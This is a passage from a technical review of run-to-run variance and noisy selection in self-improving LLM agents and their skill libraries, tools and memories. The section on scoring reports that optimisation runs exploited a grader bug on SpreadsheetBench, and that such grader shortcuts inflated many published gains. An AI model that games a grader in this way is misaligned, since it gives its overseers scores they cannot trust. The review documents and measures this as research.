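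A high success rate also reduces the spread, because few tasks are left to fail. Shi and colleagues repeated the learning with a rival method, RetroAgent, which scored 94.9% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with 0.6 for Skill1. They interpret Skill1's lower figure as a sign of more stable learning. By the formula, however, chance alone should make the standard deviation 1.4 times as large at RetroAgent's success rate as at Skill1's 97.5%, and the reported ratio is 1.5. The difference in success rates could therefore explain nearly all of the difference in spread.

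Chen and colleagues report their spread as a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is below 6.4% in every test. Even a standard deviation of 3.2 points means the best of five runs should finish about 7.5 points above the worst.

ERSkill's main results come from one of the five runs. In that run, the share of answers judged correct was 0.8 to 3.0 points above the five-run average in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The difference matters most on LongMemEval with the Qwen model, where the main result of 59.4% is 3.6 points above the strongest rival, but the five-run average of 56.4% is only 0.6 points above that rival.

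### Libraries of the same size

SLIM records in the most detail how a library changes in repeated runs. Every ten training steps, it tests a few of the most frequently used skills by comparing the agent's success rate with and without each one. It keeps a skill that adds at least 3 percentage points and retires one that adds almost nothing in repeated tests. When the agent keeps failing at a kind of task, another model writes new skills for it.

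With the model Qwen3-4B, the library peaked at 46, 53 and 43 skills in the three runs and finished with 21, 20 and 19. With Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 40, 48 and 45 and finished with 15, 14 and 15. For each model, the final sizes were almost the same even though the peaks differed. Shen and colleagues conclude that, for a given model, the boundary between what it has learned and what it still needs as written skills is reproducible.

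The counts show only that the number of skills is consistent across runs. The paper does not compare which skills each run kept. If two runs each keep 20 of the 38 starting skills, they could share as few as 2, or about 10.5 on average if the choices were random. Newly written skills could reduce the overlap further. In the original run with Qwen3-4B, SLIM added 16 skills and retired 33.

SLIM's rule for retiring skills can produce libraries of the same size with different contents. Suppose two skills both tell the agent to wash an object before putting it away, and one also lists good places to look for a sink. If the agent manages without the list, removing either skill alone makes no difference, so SLIM can retire whichever it tests first. The remaining skill then becomes necessary. A second run that tests them in the opposite order can keep the skill the first run retired and end with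 the same number of skills.

A library's size also does not determine its quality. When Shen and colleagues started SLIM with no skills, it finished with 18 skills and a success rate of 76.4%. When they started it with the usual 38 skills, it finished with 21 and a success rate of 87.5%. When they replaced 30% of the starting skills with unsuitable ones, it finished with 25 and a success rate of 85.6%. The models trained alongside these libraries also differed, so the skills may not explain all of the difference in success rates.

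Skill1 shows the same problem more clearly because its library is limited to 5,000 skills. Both the full system and a version that stored raw recordings of past attempts instead of condensed advice reached that limit within 100 training steps. Their libraries were then the same size, but the full system's success rate was 97.5% and the other version's was 92.4%.

Equal scores can be just as uninformative if the agent doesn't need its library. On SearchQA, a set of search questions, the SLIM agent scored 41.0% both with and without its remaining skills, so separate runs would have similar scores even if their skills had nothing in common. On the household tasks, however, the same agent's success rate fell from 87.5% to 72.7% without its library.

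Shen and colleagues gave one final library to an untrained model, which raised the model's success rate on household tasks to 65.8%, compared with 63.3% with the starting skills and 41.4% with no skills. Repeating this test on the same model with the final library from each run would show whether the libraries are equally useful, without the effects of separate model training.

Zhang and colleagues note that the Darwin Gödel Machine can implement the same feature, such as more precise file editing, in ways that perform very differently. Comparing its runs would therefore require comparing their code, which they do not do for their three runs.

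### Why a test may narrow the spread

SLIM and ERSkill apply the same test to new artifacts in every run. As in the urn with a test, this should remove bad artifacts whichever run produces them. ERSkill keeps a new search sequence only if it does better than all the others on at least one validation question. Before using the sequence, the system also checks that overall accuracy does not drop.

These tests raise the average score. When Chen and colleagues accepted every new sequence, accuracy on LoCoMo with the Qwen model fell from 70.1% to 60.5%. When Shen and colleagues replaced SLIM's test with random decisions, success on the household tasks fell from 87.5% to 68.8%. The tests may also make runs more alike, but this is a guess, because neither paper reports repeated runs of these weaker versions.

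ERSkill's runs also have much less room to diverge than those of an agent that writes arbitrary code, because ERSkill always starts with the same three one-step sequences and never invents new operations. In one experiment with the Qwen model, it generated only eight candidates and adopted three. The starting sequences alone reached 63.4% accuracy, so most of the final 70.1% came from what every run shares.

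The Darwin Gödel Machine also reduces the effect of bad luck by keeping old versions in its archive. A harmful change affects only the versions built on it, and the system can return to an earlier one. It can also keep building on a version after a temporary drop in performance, and the line of versions leading to the best agent in the SWE-bench run included two such drops. When the system always built on the latest working version, its score on the 50 Polyglot tasks stayed at the initial 14%, compared with 38% for the full system.

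Merging skills may also help. *SKILLPYRAMID* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that extracts the steps shared by several written skills into a separate skill, which the others then refer to. The agent adds a new skill only after using it to succeed at the current task. On household tasks, success was steadier late in the sequence than when the agent just added new skills to a list. However, this result concerns stability within one learning run rather than agreement between runs.

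Xiong and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make their results reproducible, but repeated runs of the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues still diverged at that setting. Xiong and colleagues' system can't remove an accepted skill that later proves wrong, so a chance error in one skill could spread to others that reuse that skill.

Developing an agent against a test can reduce variation between runs only in what the test measures. Chen and colleagues developed ERSkill's sequences on LoCoMo and then used them unchanged on LongMemEval. With the Qwen model, the standard deviation between runs rose from 1.3 points on LoCoMo to 3.2 on LongMemEval. LongMemEval has fewer questions, but that would explain a rise to only about 1.7. With GPT-5.4-nano, the standard deviation rose from 2.0 to 2.6, which is about what the smaller number of questions would explain. The Qwen result might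 mean that the libraries differed in ways that LoCoMo did not reveal, but five runs are too few to be sure.

### How far the results conflict with the Salesforce study

The developers' results conflict less with those of Ye and colleagues than they first seem to. In four WebArena domains, Ye and colleagues found standard deviations of 2.3 to 3.9 points for ReasoningBank, not far above many of the developers' figures. Unlike Ye and colleagues, the developers rarely repeat runs of a baseline without learning, so even a small spread in their papers could be larger than the baseline's.

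SLIM's evaluation includes something close to this baseline. Shen and colleagues also trained agents three times with Skill0, which gradually withdraws its written skills until none are left, and with SkillRL, which keeps adding them.

| Standard deviation, in points | Skill0 | SkillRL | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Household tasks, Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
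| SearchQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Skill0 varied least in all four comparisons. If the three methods were equally variable, the same method would vary least in all four only about 4% of the time. Skill0 also had the lowest success rate on the household tasks, where chance should have made it vary more than the others. The pattern agrees with the Salesforce finding that keeping artifacts increases the spread, although each figure comes from only three runs.

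The studies also score agents at different times. The Salesforce study counts early mistakes towards the final score, whereas Shen and colleagues froze the finished model and library before testing them on separate tasks. The order of SLIM's training tasks also varied between runs, but the agent practised the same six kinds of household task throughout, so it had time to recover from an unlucky start. The Salesforce agents went through a varied list of website tasks only once.

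## Noisy scores and the choice of what to keep

SLIM, ERSkill and most other systems that improve skills keep a change only if the changed agent scores well enough on some tasks. The score depends partly on luck, so one learning run may keep a change that another run rejects, and each run then builds on its own choice.

The evidence on this comes from studies of prompts, written skills, memories and harnesses. Some of the skills can include scripts and some of the harnesses are code, but none of the studies tests selection in a library of executable tools.

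### A two-point improvement on 50 tasks

Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks, and a new version of one tool would raise its success rate by 2 percentage points. The system tries both versions once on each of 50 tasks and keeps the one with the higher score, tossing a coin if they tie. If all the attempts are independent, each score has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.005. The difference between the scores has twice that variance, 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 10 points. The true advantage is only a fifth of this, so the better version wins with probability

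Φ(2 / 10) = 58%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. Φ reaches 90% at x = 1.28, so choosing correctly 90% of the time takes

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.28 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,050

attempts with each version.

If each learning run picks the better version with probability q, two runs that face this choice pick different versions with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 49% when q is 58%, almost the same as if both runs had tossed a coin, and still 18% when q is 90%.

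Real comparisons are somewhat less noisy. If two runs of the same agent gave different results on 24% of tasks, about the middle of the range for fixed-tool agents on GAIA, the standard deviation of the difference over 50 tasks would be 6.9 points. The better version would then score higher 61% of the time.

### What repeated attempts can and cannot cure

The 2,050 attempts could be one at each of 2,050 tasks or 41 at each of 50 tasks. These are equally informative only if the new tool helps equally on every task. Suppose instead that its effect averages 2 points but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average effect over 50 randomly chosen tasks then has a standard deviation of 20/√50, or 2.8 points. This leaves a 24% chance that the tool lowers the average score on those 50 tasks even though it helps overall, in which case more attempts at the same tasks would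 strengthen the evidence for the wrong conclusion.

| Attempts at each of the 50 tasks | Better version wins, same effect on every task | Better version wins, effect varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 16 | 79% | 71% |
| 41 | 90% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 76% |

With 2,050 different tasks, the better version would win 90% of the time in both cases. Adding new tasks therefore helps more than repeating old ones, but developers may not have enough of them. Terminal-Bench, for example, has only 89.

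In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), SkillOpt, a method that edits a written skill, accepted one of 20 edits on HotpotQA. The edit raised the score on the 100 questions used for selection from 62.0 to 77.6 points but lowered it by 3.2 points on other questions. By the paper's estimate, the best of 20 equally good candidates would appear to gain more than 9 points only 5% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the 15.6-point gain, and the edit may have suited something particular to the selection questions.

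### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing among several candidates adds a bias. If four candidates are equally good and each gets one attempt at 50 tasks, the best score will be about 7 points too high on average, simply because it belongs to the luckiest candidate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model how much of a winner's lead is real:

expected true lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

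Both leads are measured from the average of the candidates, s is the standard deviation of their true quality, and e is the standard deviation of the independent noise in their scores. If s is 3 points and e is 7.1 points, as it would be for 50 attempts, the fraction is 9/59. A candidate that scored 10 points above the average would then have a true quality only about 1.5 points above it.

Hu and Tang tested this on prompts by having Qwen models rewrite their own one-sentence instructions for classifying questions, recognising what bank customers want and solving arithmetic problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. When the set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on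 it than on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

An inflated score also becomes the threshold that later candidates must beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though the urn models lock in through a different mechanism. A run that happened to keep an overrated instruction may reject real improvements for several rounds, while a run with a more accurate score accepts them. The high threshold also blocks harmful candidates, so its overall effect is unclear.

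### The Resolution Hypothesis

Zeng and colleagues ran the largest study of this problem, covering seven methods and six models with more than ten million model calls. They define the resolution of an evaluation as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. Their Resolution Hypothesis is that models do propose better artifacts, but methods stall because they can't identify them.

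Noisy scores affect comparisons between methods as well as the choice of what to keep within one. Zeng and colleagues compared the average results of methods, and of agents without learning, on the same model and benchmark. In 217 of 341 comparisons, the gap between the averages was smaller than one standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. If a researcher tested four methods that edit prompts, skills or memories, running each once, the best method would score highest only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess. On the other three benchmarks, it would score highest 51% to 73% of the time.

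They conclude that typical margins between methods are smaller than the difference between two runs of one method. The median published margin is 3.4 points. Based on their typical standard deviations, two runs of the same method would differ by more than that on Terminal-Bench (about 4.6 points) but by less on SpreadsheetBench (about 1.9).

Zeng and colleagues tested whether models propose helpful artifacts. They had a model write 100 skills from recordings of ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on ten other tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%. Picking the best skill for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%, but the same procedure would have given 58.4% if all the skills had been equally good, so about 3.4 points of the gain came from real differences between skills.

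They also report that the best single skill scored 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence because each skill had only 160 attempts. With that many attempts, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could, on average, score up to about 10 points above the mean.

A second experiment, using another 100 skills and eleven tasks, tested whether common selection rules can find the better skills. Choosing between two skills by the result of one attempt picked the better one 49.7% of the time. The rules of SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a skill document, and GEPA, which rewrites prompts, used two attempts and were right 48.6% of the time. Models that read a recording of the attempt did no better, at 45.4% to 49.0%.

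This test is harsher than real selection, because each decision rested on one or two attempts at a single task. In the learning runs on Terminal-Bench, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA score candidates on up to 18 validation tasks. If one skill solves a task 55% of the time and another 45%, choosing between them after one attempt each, with a coin toss for ties, picks the better skill only 55% of the time. Results close to chance are therefore expected when skills differ little.

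The third experiment is more realistic. Zeng and colleagues took eight learning runs for each combination of these two methods and two models, and retested every version of the artifact eight times on the same 18 tasks. The recorded scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during learning, but the retest scores changed by between +0.4 and −3.2 points, so nearly all the apparent progress was luck.

### How far selection explains the spread

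The same runs started with identical artifacts but diverged. By the last round, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 to 5.0 points after subtracting execution noise. Zeng and colleagues describe this as an unguided random walk, which corresponds to a = 1 in the recursion, where an existing gap does not fade.

Those figures are for the 18 tasks used for selection. On 53 other Terminal-Bench tasks, the estimated standard deviations between runs for the same four combinations of method and model were 0, 1.0, 1.5 and 6.0 points. Only one combination showed a large spread, so some of the differences may not have mattered outside the selection tasks.

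Noisy selection also can't be the only cause of divergence. On three benchmarks, Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank keep everything they write and never compare scores, yet their runs still diverge. The table shows the standard deviation between learning runs, in points, averaged over the six models in Zeng and colleagues' results.

| Method | Keeps a change only if it scores well | SpreadsheetBench | OfficeQA | ALFWorld |
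|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt-Lite | Yes | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| GEPA | Yes | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Trace2Skill | No | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | No | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Trace2Skill varied more than either method with a selection step, and ReasoningBank varied least. Zeng and colleagues treat keeping everything as an extreme form of poor selection, since it also lets in harmful changes. But luck in scoring can't have caused those differences, so most of them must come from the model's sampling while it attempted tasks and wrote its notes.

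The study has other limits. The three experiments on candidates all used Terminal-Bench, and the retests covered only two methods. The models' weights never changed, unlike in SLIM. Zeng and colleagues also leave open whether the hypothesis applies to programs that solve a task directly and get the same score every time, as some executable tools could.

### Skills that perform like the starting skill

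In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind Memento-Skills, asked whether selected changes hold up on new tasks. Three methods, GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, started from the same written skill, which tells the agent to verify its work before saying it has finished. They selected changes using at most 30 tasks. The researchers then ran each resulting skill three times on separate tests of command-line work, customer service and business software.

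Across sixteen learned skills and two models, success was 0.1 percentage points higher than with the starting skill. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the starting skill's best and worst runs differed by 4.0 to 8.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Seven of nine learned skills differed from the starting skill by less than this gap. The other two were clearly worse, by 7.4 and 11.1 points.

That comparison is a reasonable rough test because, with three runs each, the gap between the best and worst run is on average about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two three-run means. But the gap measures only execution noise. Each method learned only once per setting, so the results don't show how much its skills would differ if it learned again.

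The researchers also replayed the selection process with candidates identical to the starting skill. A rule that accepts any higher score accepted them 24% to 41% of the time. For the nine DeepSeek skills, the replays had a 25% to 94% chance of matching or exceeding the reported gain, so the gains are weak evidence of improvement. One reason is that the SkillOpt and GEPA runs measured their gains from the starting skill's lowest score.

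Adding attempts did not solve this problem. When the rule compared total scores over three runs, it accepted 34% to 45% of unchanged candidates, more than with one run. If two versions are equally good, the new one wins with probability

(1 − probability of a tie) / 2

More attempts make ties rarer, so this probability approaches one half. Two learning runs can then keep different versions of a skill almost at random, no matter how carefully they score each version.

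A stricter rule, which requires the new version to win in two separate runs, reduced the acceptance rate for unchanged candidates to 6–17% and still accepted 55–94% of candidates that truly solved two more tasks. Requiring a large enough margin in one run reduced false acceptances to about 3%, but on two of the benchmarks it also rejected roughly four out of five of those real improvements.

An agent can behave very differently and still have the same success rate. In the business tests, 56% of the changes the agent made with the starting skill happened in the same step as another change. With each of the three DeepSeek skills, this fell to 0.3% or less because the skills included an instruction to make changes one at a time, but the success rate did not improve. Three separate methods had produced the same habit, perhaps because the same model wrote all the rules.

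*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern of gains and losses in agents with evolved harnesses. (This team is different from those behind Voyager and AWM.) All sixteen agents began solving some tasks and stopped solving others. One agent's reliability rose by 5.2 points although it stopped solving ten tasks. Most gains in reliability also made the agent more expensive to run.

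The study also found that the benefit of a change can differ once the agent combines it with others. A system that accepts changes one at a time may therefore keep a change for a benefit that later disappears. Two runs that accept the same changes in different orders could also score them differently, even without noise.

### Accepting every change

One response to noisy selection is to stop rejecting changes. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a system in which one model session rewrites an agent's skills (folders of instructions that can include scripts) over several rounds. The system keeps every new set, and the model can undo a change if the next round's attempts show that it did harm.

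The agent tries each training task three times per round. On a spreadsheet benchmark, 7% to 21% of tasks had mixed results across the three attempts, depending on the round and the set of tasks. On a banking customer-service benchmark, the range was 16% to 53%. The survey covers 43 other skill-improvement systems, not counting the two used for comparison, and 35 of them try each task only once. Three attempts are still few, since a task with a 50% success rate gives three identical results a quarter of the time.

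The two comparison systems, SkillOpt and SkillBoost, rejected several candidates when they had detailed feedback. Each rejection depended on the results of two tasks or fewer, so another set of attempts could have reversed any of them.

With detailed feedback, the agent passed 126 of 312 attempts at new spreadsheet tasks using EvoSkill v2's final skills, compared with 102 using SkillOpt's and 81 without skills. However, the model that wrote EvoSkill v2's skills had access to more correct answers than the competing systems did. When all the systems learned only whether each attempt had passed, EvoSkill v2 passed 105 and SkillOpt 107. Huang and colleagues did not test their system with a rejection step, so it's unclear how much accepting everything contributed. They also report only one learning run per setting. Accepting everything removes one source of chance, but the between-run differences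 in the Trace2Skill table suggest that separate runs could still diverge.

### Better scores or more agreement

More careful scoring should improve the average result, but it doesn't necessarily make learning runs more alike. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 16 learning runs of SkillOpt-Lite, scoring each candidate on 16 attempts per validation task instead of one. The average final success rate rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's from 64.8% to 72.7%.

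The gap between the best run and the average therefore grew from 3.4 to 8.3 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation between runs would have risen from about 1.9 to 4.7 points, although a single exceptional run could also explain the wider gap. When candidates were scored on single attempts, runs tended to stall within four rounds because a mediocre candidate had received a lucky score. With more accurate scores, some runs could keep improving and move further ahead of the others.

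In Hu and Tang's experiments, by contrast, better scoring reduced the spread between runs. For the smaller Qwen model on question classification, using 256 selection questions instead of 16 raised the average gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. The published standard errors imply that the standard deviation across eight learning runs fell from 8.2 to 2.0 points. For a larger model, the average gain rose from 14.0 to 20.4 points, but the standard deviation barely changed, from 2.0 to 1.7.

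Both results could be right if agreement between runs depends on the improvements available. Accurate scoring should lead most runs to the same change when that change gives a large benefit, but when many small improvements are available, runs can accept different ones and all get better.

In an example of the first case, the version of SpreadsheetBench released with one method had a grader error that treated every formula as an empty cell, so writing plain values instead added about 30 points. All eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found this trick. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the grader, the trick added about 6 points, and only 2 of 12 newly learned artifacts used it. The later runs used other models, so the comparison is not clean, but a large reward for a shortcut can lead separate runs to the same shortcut.

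Such shortcuts explain many of the largest published gains. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, adding one sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain. When the researchers fixed the graders that had shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

A cautious rule can also make runs agree by preventing change. HarnessLens, which accepts a new harness only after several checks, returned its starting harness in 47 of 71 runs with repaired graders, so those runs ended with identical harnesses but no improvement.

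### The cost of careful scoring

The 2,050 attempts in the example are for one version of one tool. GEPA had at most 128 scored attempts for an entire learning run on Terminal-Bench, so it could not have reliably measured a two-point difference. Scoring each candidate 16 times instead of once also takes 16 times as much compute for validation.

Scoring each candidate on more questions leaves less of a fixed budget for trying new ones. Hu and Tang gave GEPA 2,250 scored attempts. It built up 91 candidate programs with 16 selection questions and 9 with 256. The real gain on question classification was about the same, 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256, so the larger number of candidates roughly made up for the poorer scoring. However, the run with 16 questions overstated its gain far more.

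A separate set of questions can correct that overstatement. When Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 questions that the system had never used for selection, the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra attempts, a tenth of the number the system had used to score candidates. The extra scoring makes the reported progress more accurate but doesn't change which instruction the system keeps.

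Zeng and colleagues suggest measuring intermediate behaviour alongside the final pass-or-fail result, such as whether an agent's checks let it detect a failure. This measure had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than the final result. They recommend it for diagnosis, not selection, because an agent can check its work more carefully without solving more tasks.

Developers can check some properties of executable tools with less computation by running each tool on recorded inputs. A single test is often enough because the output doesn't vary. These tests can't measure how much a working tool will help the agent on later tasks.

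## Whether a finished library makes an agent steadier

Chance differences between tool libraries can make learning runs diverge, but a finished library can also make executions of the same agent more alike, because the steps it stores as code no longer vary. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It describes an alarm system at Amazon whose artifacts are executable tools.

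### An alarm procedure turned into 44 tools

The system covers the outbound dock of a warehouse, the last stop before packages leave. When an alarm goes off, for example because a blocked conveyor has left robots idle, an agent follows a written procedure to find the cause and choose a response. The procedure is a decision tree with 44 decision nodes and 19 possible actions. Some nodes test whether a metric has crossed a threshold, some identify the fault, and others check whether an expensive action, such as shutting down a robot, is justified. For each alarm, the agent goes through 3 to 10 nodes.

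In the original design, the main agent handed each node to a sub-agent, which wrote new code to query the warehouse's data and answered in free text. The sub-agent sometimes departed from the procedure, for instance by substituting a similar metric, and sometimes reached the right conclusion but reported it incorrectly to the main agent.

The new design has one tool for each node, which models build in advance:

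1. A sub-agent works through three past cases. The system records its code, the data it received and whether its verdict was right.
2. A tool-making model writes a function based on this record and the text of the procedure. The function returns true, false or "no data", along with the measured value and the threshold.
3. The system runs the function on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers.
4. If any answers are wrong, a model diagnoses the failures and the tool-maker rewrites the function, for up to three rounds. The version that passes the most cases goes into the library.

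If a tool raises an error during an alarm, the sub-agent writes fresh code for that node, and the other nodes keep their tools. Kujanpää and colleagues prepared the agent for this by training it partly on examples with some or all of the tools missing. The fresh code keeps the agent working but brings back the variation that the tool had removed.

### Speed in production, accuracy on past alarms

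The tools have handled more than 5,000 alarms in production. The published production results cover speed and the amount of text the model generates, while the error rates come from 1,500 past alarms.

| Measure | Source | Fresh code | Stored tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per alarm (fresh code = 100) | Production | 100 | 58 |
| 99th percentile of time (fresh code = 100) | Production | 100 | 59 |
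| Tokens generated per alarm | Production | 14,998 | 6,225 |
| Error rate, Qwen3 32B | Past alarms | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Error rate, GLM-4.5-Air | Past alarms | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The 42% cut in median time was therefore measured in ordinary use, but the largest cut in errors, 53%, was not. A later design, in which the main agent calls the tools directly, cut median time by a further 62% in an offline test that kept the model the same.

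The gain in accuracy seems to come from the tools rather than the extra training. When Kujanpää and colleagues switched off the tools for the Qwen agent that had trained with tools, its accuracy fell to 96.9%, about the same as the 97.2% of an agent trained without them.

Kujanpää and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to less run-to-run variance. This is plausible given the kinds of mistakes that disappeared, but they ran each configuration three times and published only the averages. The average error rate still limits how often two runs can disagree. If an agent gets a given alarm wrong with probability p, exactly one of two runs gets it wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 2p. Two runs of the GLM agent could therefore disagree on at most 3.4% of alarms with fresh code and 1.5% with tools. The actual rates could be much lower, and could even be the same with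 fresh code as with tools.

A fixed tool can also turn an occasional mistake into a permanent one. If freshly written code gives a wrong answer 2% of the time at random, and a tool always fails on the same 2% of cases, the two are equally accurate. Writing the code afresh three times and taking the majority answer would remove most of its errors, but running the tool three times would give the same wrong answers each time.

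### Thirty builds of the same library

Kujanpää and colleagues also built the whole library 30 times with the same model and settings, one of the few direct tests of how closely separately built sets of executable tools agree. A tool passed only if it got every new test case right. The libraries had between 39 and 43 passing tools out of 44, with a median of 42. For 38 nodes, all 30 builds produced a passing tool, so the 30 versions of each tool were functionally equivalent on the test cases, even if their code differed.

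Most failures came from three nodes, which passed in 19, 3 and 0 of the 30 builds. The node with 19 passes contributes most to the disagreement between builds, since any two have a 46% chance of differing on it. On average, two builds would have different pass/fail results on about one of the 44 nodes. The failing tools missed only one to three of roughly 200 cases.

The published confidence intervals make it possible to estimate how much the pass rate varied between builds:

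| What the tool-maker had besides the procedure | Builds | Average pass rate | Standard deviation between builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 75.7% | 1.9 points |
| Record of past cases | 30 | 84.9% | 3.8 points |
| Tests and repairs | 30 | 89.3% | 4.2 points |
| Both | 30 | 94.5% | 1.8 points |

Adding either one to the procedure's text gave better libraries than the text alone, but the spread between builds was about twice as large as with both. With the text alone, builds were poor but similar. They may have failed on many of the same nodes because the text left out the same details each time.

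Unclear instructions caused much of the remaining disagreement. One node required a five-minute average, but the wording was ambiguous. In one build, the first version of the tool failed six tests only because one comparison sign was wrong. The repair loop replaced the five-minute average with a ten-minute one, so the tool failed fewer tests but no longer followed the procedure. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool-maker, adding test cases and clarifying the procedure raised the pass rate from 94.5% to 99.9%.

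An agent such as the Yunjue Agent would probably show less agreement, because it also has to decide which tools to make and has no correct answers to test them against. At Amazon, the procedure determined the list of tools, and every build used the same inputs, outputs and kind of test.

Amazon deployed a library from a single build, with 42 passing tools. In the variance split for learning runs, freezing that library removes the differences between libraries from daily operation and leaves only the variation between executions. Chance still determined which library was frozen, since another build could have produced 39 or 43 passing tools. Freezing the weakest of the five example libraries would give an agent that stays near 49%.

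### Five executions with self-made skills

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) provides some evidence on skills, which here are folders of written instructions that can include scripts. The agent first attempts a task without skills. If it produces a usable solution, it turns its record of the work into a skill. It then attempts the same task five more times with that skill fixed, so any variation between those five attempts comes from execution.

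On one task, designing a controller for a car's cruise control, the agent succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts without a skill and in all 5 with one. The skill contained the control equation, advice on tuning and the required file format, so the agent no longer had to work these out.

Lin and colleagues compared the variation with that of two other agents, each using skills it had made itself. All three used GPT-5.5, and each attempt received a reward between 0 and 1.

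| Agent | Tasks with a skill | Average reward | Average standard deviation per task | Tasks with mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47 of 75 | 85.2% | 0.109 | 13 |
| Codex | 47 of 75 | 75.8% | 0.124 | 17 |
| Claude Code | 44 of 75 | 75.5% | 0.182 | 21 |

Each row covers only the tasks for which that agent had made a skill, so the three sets of tasks can differ. These tasks are also easier than average. Without skills, MUSE-Autoskill scored 74.9% on its 47 tasks but 46.95% on all 75, which implies that it scored essentially zero on the other 28. The comparison therefore leaves out the tasks the agent always failed, and nobody knows how steady it would be on those tasks if it had skills for them.

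As with Skill1, a higher success rate may explain some of the steadiness. In a simple calculation that treats all pass-or-fail tasks alike, raising the success rate from 75.8% to 85.2% would by itself lower the standard deviation by about 17%. MUSE-Autoskill's standard deviation is only 12% lower than Codex's, so its skills may not have made the agent steadier in any other way. The difference from Claude Code is too large for the success rate alone to explain, though the different tasks could contribute to it.

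Lin and colleagues also ran every task five times without skills, but their stability comparison covers only runs with self-made skills. Comparing the same 47 tasks with and without skills would show more directly whether the skills reduced variation. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluation with the experts' original skills and found that even good written skills leave a lot of variation.

### Notes that agents ignore

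A frozen library can make an agent steadier only if the agent uses it. To test whether agents use their memories, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, damaged those memories and checked whether performance changed. The study covered four learning methods, 13 models and 9 sets of tasks. The memories contained full recordings of earlier attempts and short notes summarising them, but no executable tools.

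Agents generally relied on the recordings. When the researchers emptied the recordings or replaced them with recordings of unrelated tasks, success fell substantially on most tasks. Similar changes to the notes usually made little difference, even for agents that had only notes. With ReasoningBank, which keeps only notes, removing them lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols had almost no effect. The agent therefore seemed to benefit more from having some text than from its content.

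Zhao and colleagues give three reasons: many notes are too vague to guide an action, models rely more on the immediate context than on retrieved advice, and the model's existing knowledge is enough for some tasks. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the notes.

If an agent ignores its notes, freezing them will not make its behaviour more predictable, and two learning runs can end with different notes and still behave alike. In the Salesforce study, which used ReasoningBank on the same website benchmark, the note recommending the Haversine formula did seem to change behaviour. That note described a specific calculation, so it may have been easier to act on than most. Average success rates can also hide a change in how an agent works.

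An agent can't misread the steps inside a tool the way it can misread a note, but it can choose not to call the tool. The agent usually didn't call the functions made from Agent Workflow Memory's workflows. Amazon's agent has less choice because its procedure specifies which check comes next.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from MUSE-Autoskill's, tested how much a library matters by switching it off. Their agents worked in simulated financial markets, with memories and skills frozen at each checkpoint. Without its learned skills, an agent using the method SkillBoost scored 1.24 lower on the benchmark's scale, while one using SkillGrad scored only 0.005 lower, so freezing SkillGrad's skills would probably have done little to steady the agent in that test.

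### Repeating a call that no longer works

A stored procedure can keep an agent consistent even after the procedure is no longer correct. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with six models and three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting with the participants listed in a field called `attendees`. The service then renamed the field to `guests` without notice, and the agent had to schedule another meeting. If the agent used the old field, the service accepted the request but saved the meeting without participants.

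In the hardest version of the test, the meaning of a number changed and the documentation did not explain the new meaning. For example, priority 1 might change from the highest to the lowest. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 100% for agents with up-to-date experience and 23% for agents with outdated experience. Every agent with outdated experience used the old meaning on its first attempt, so experience made the agents more uniform even when it made their first attempts wrong.

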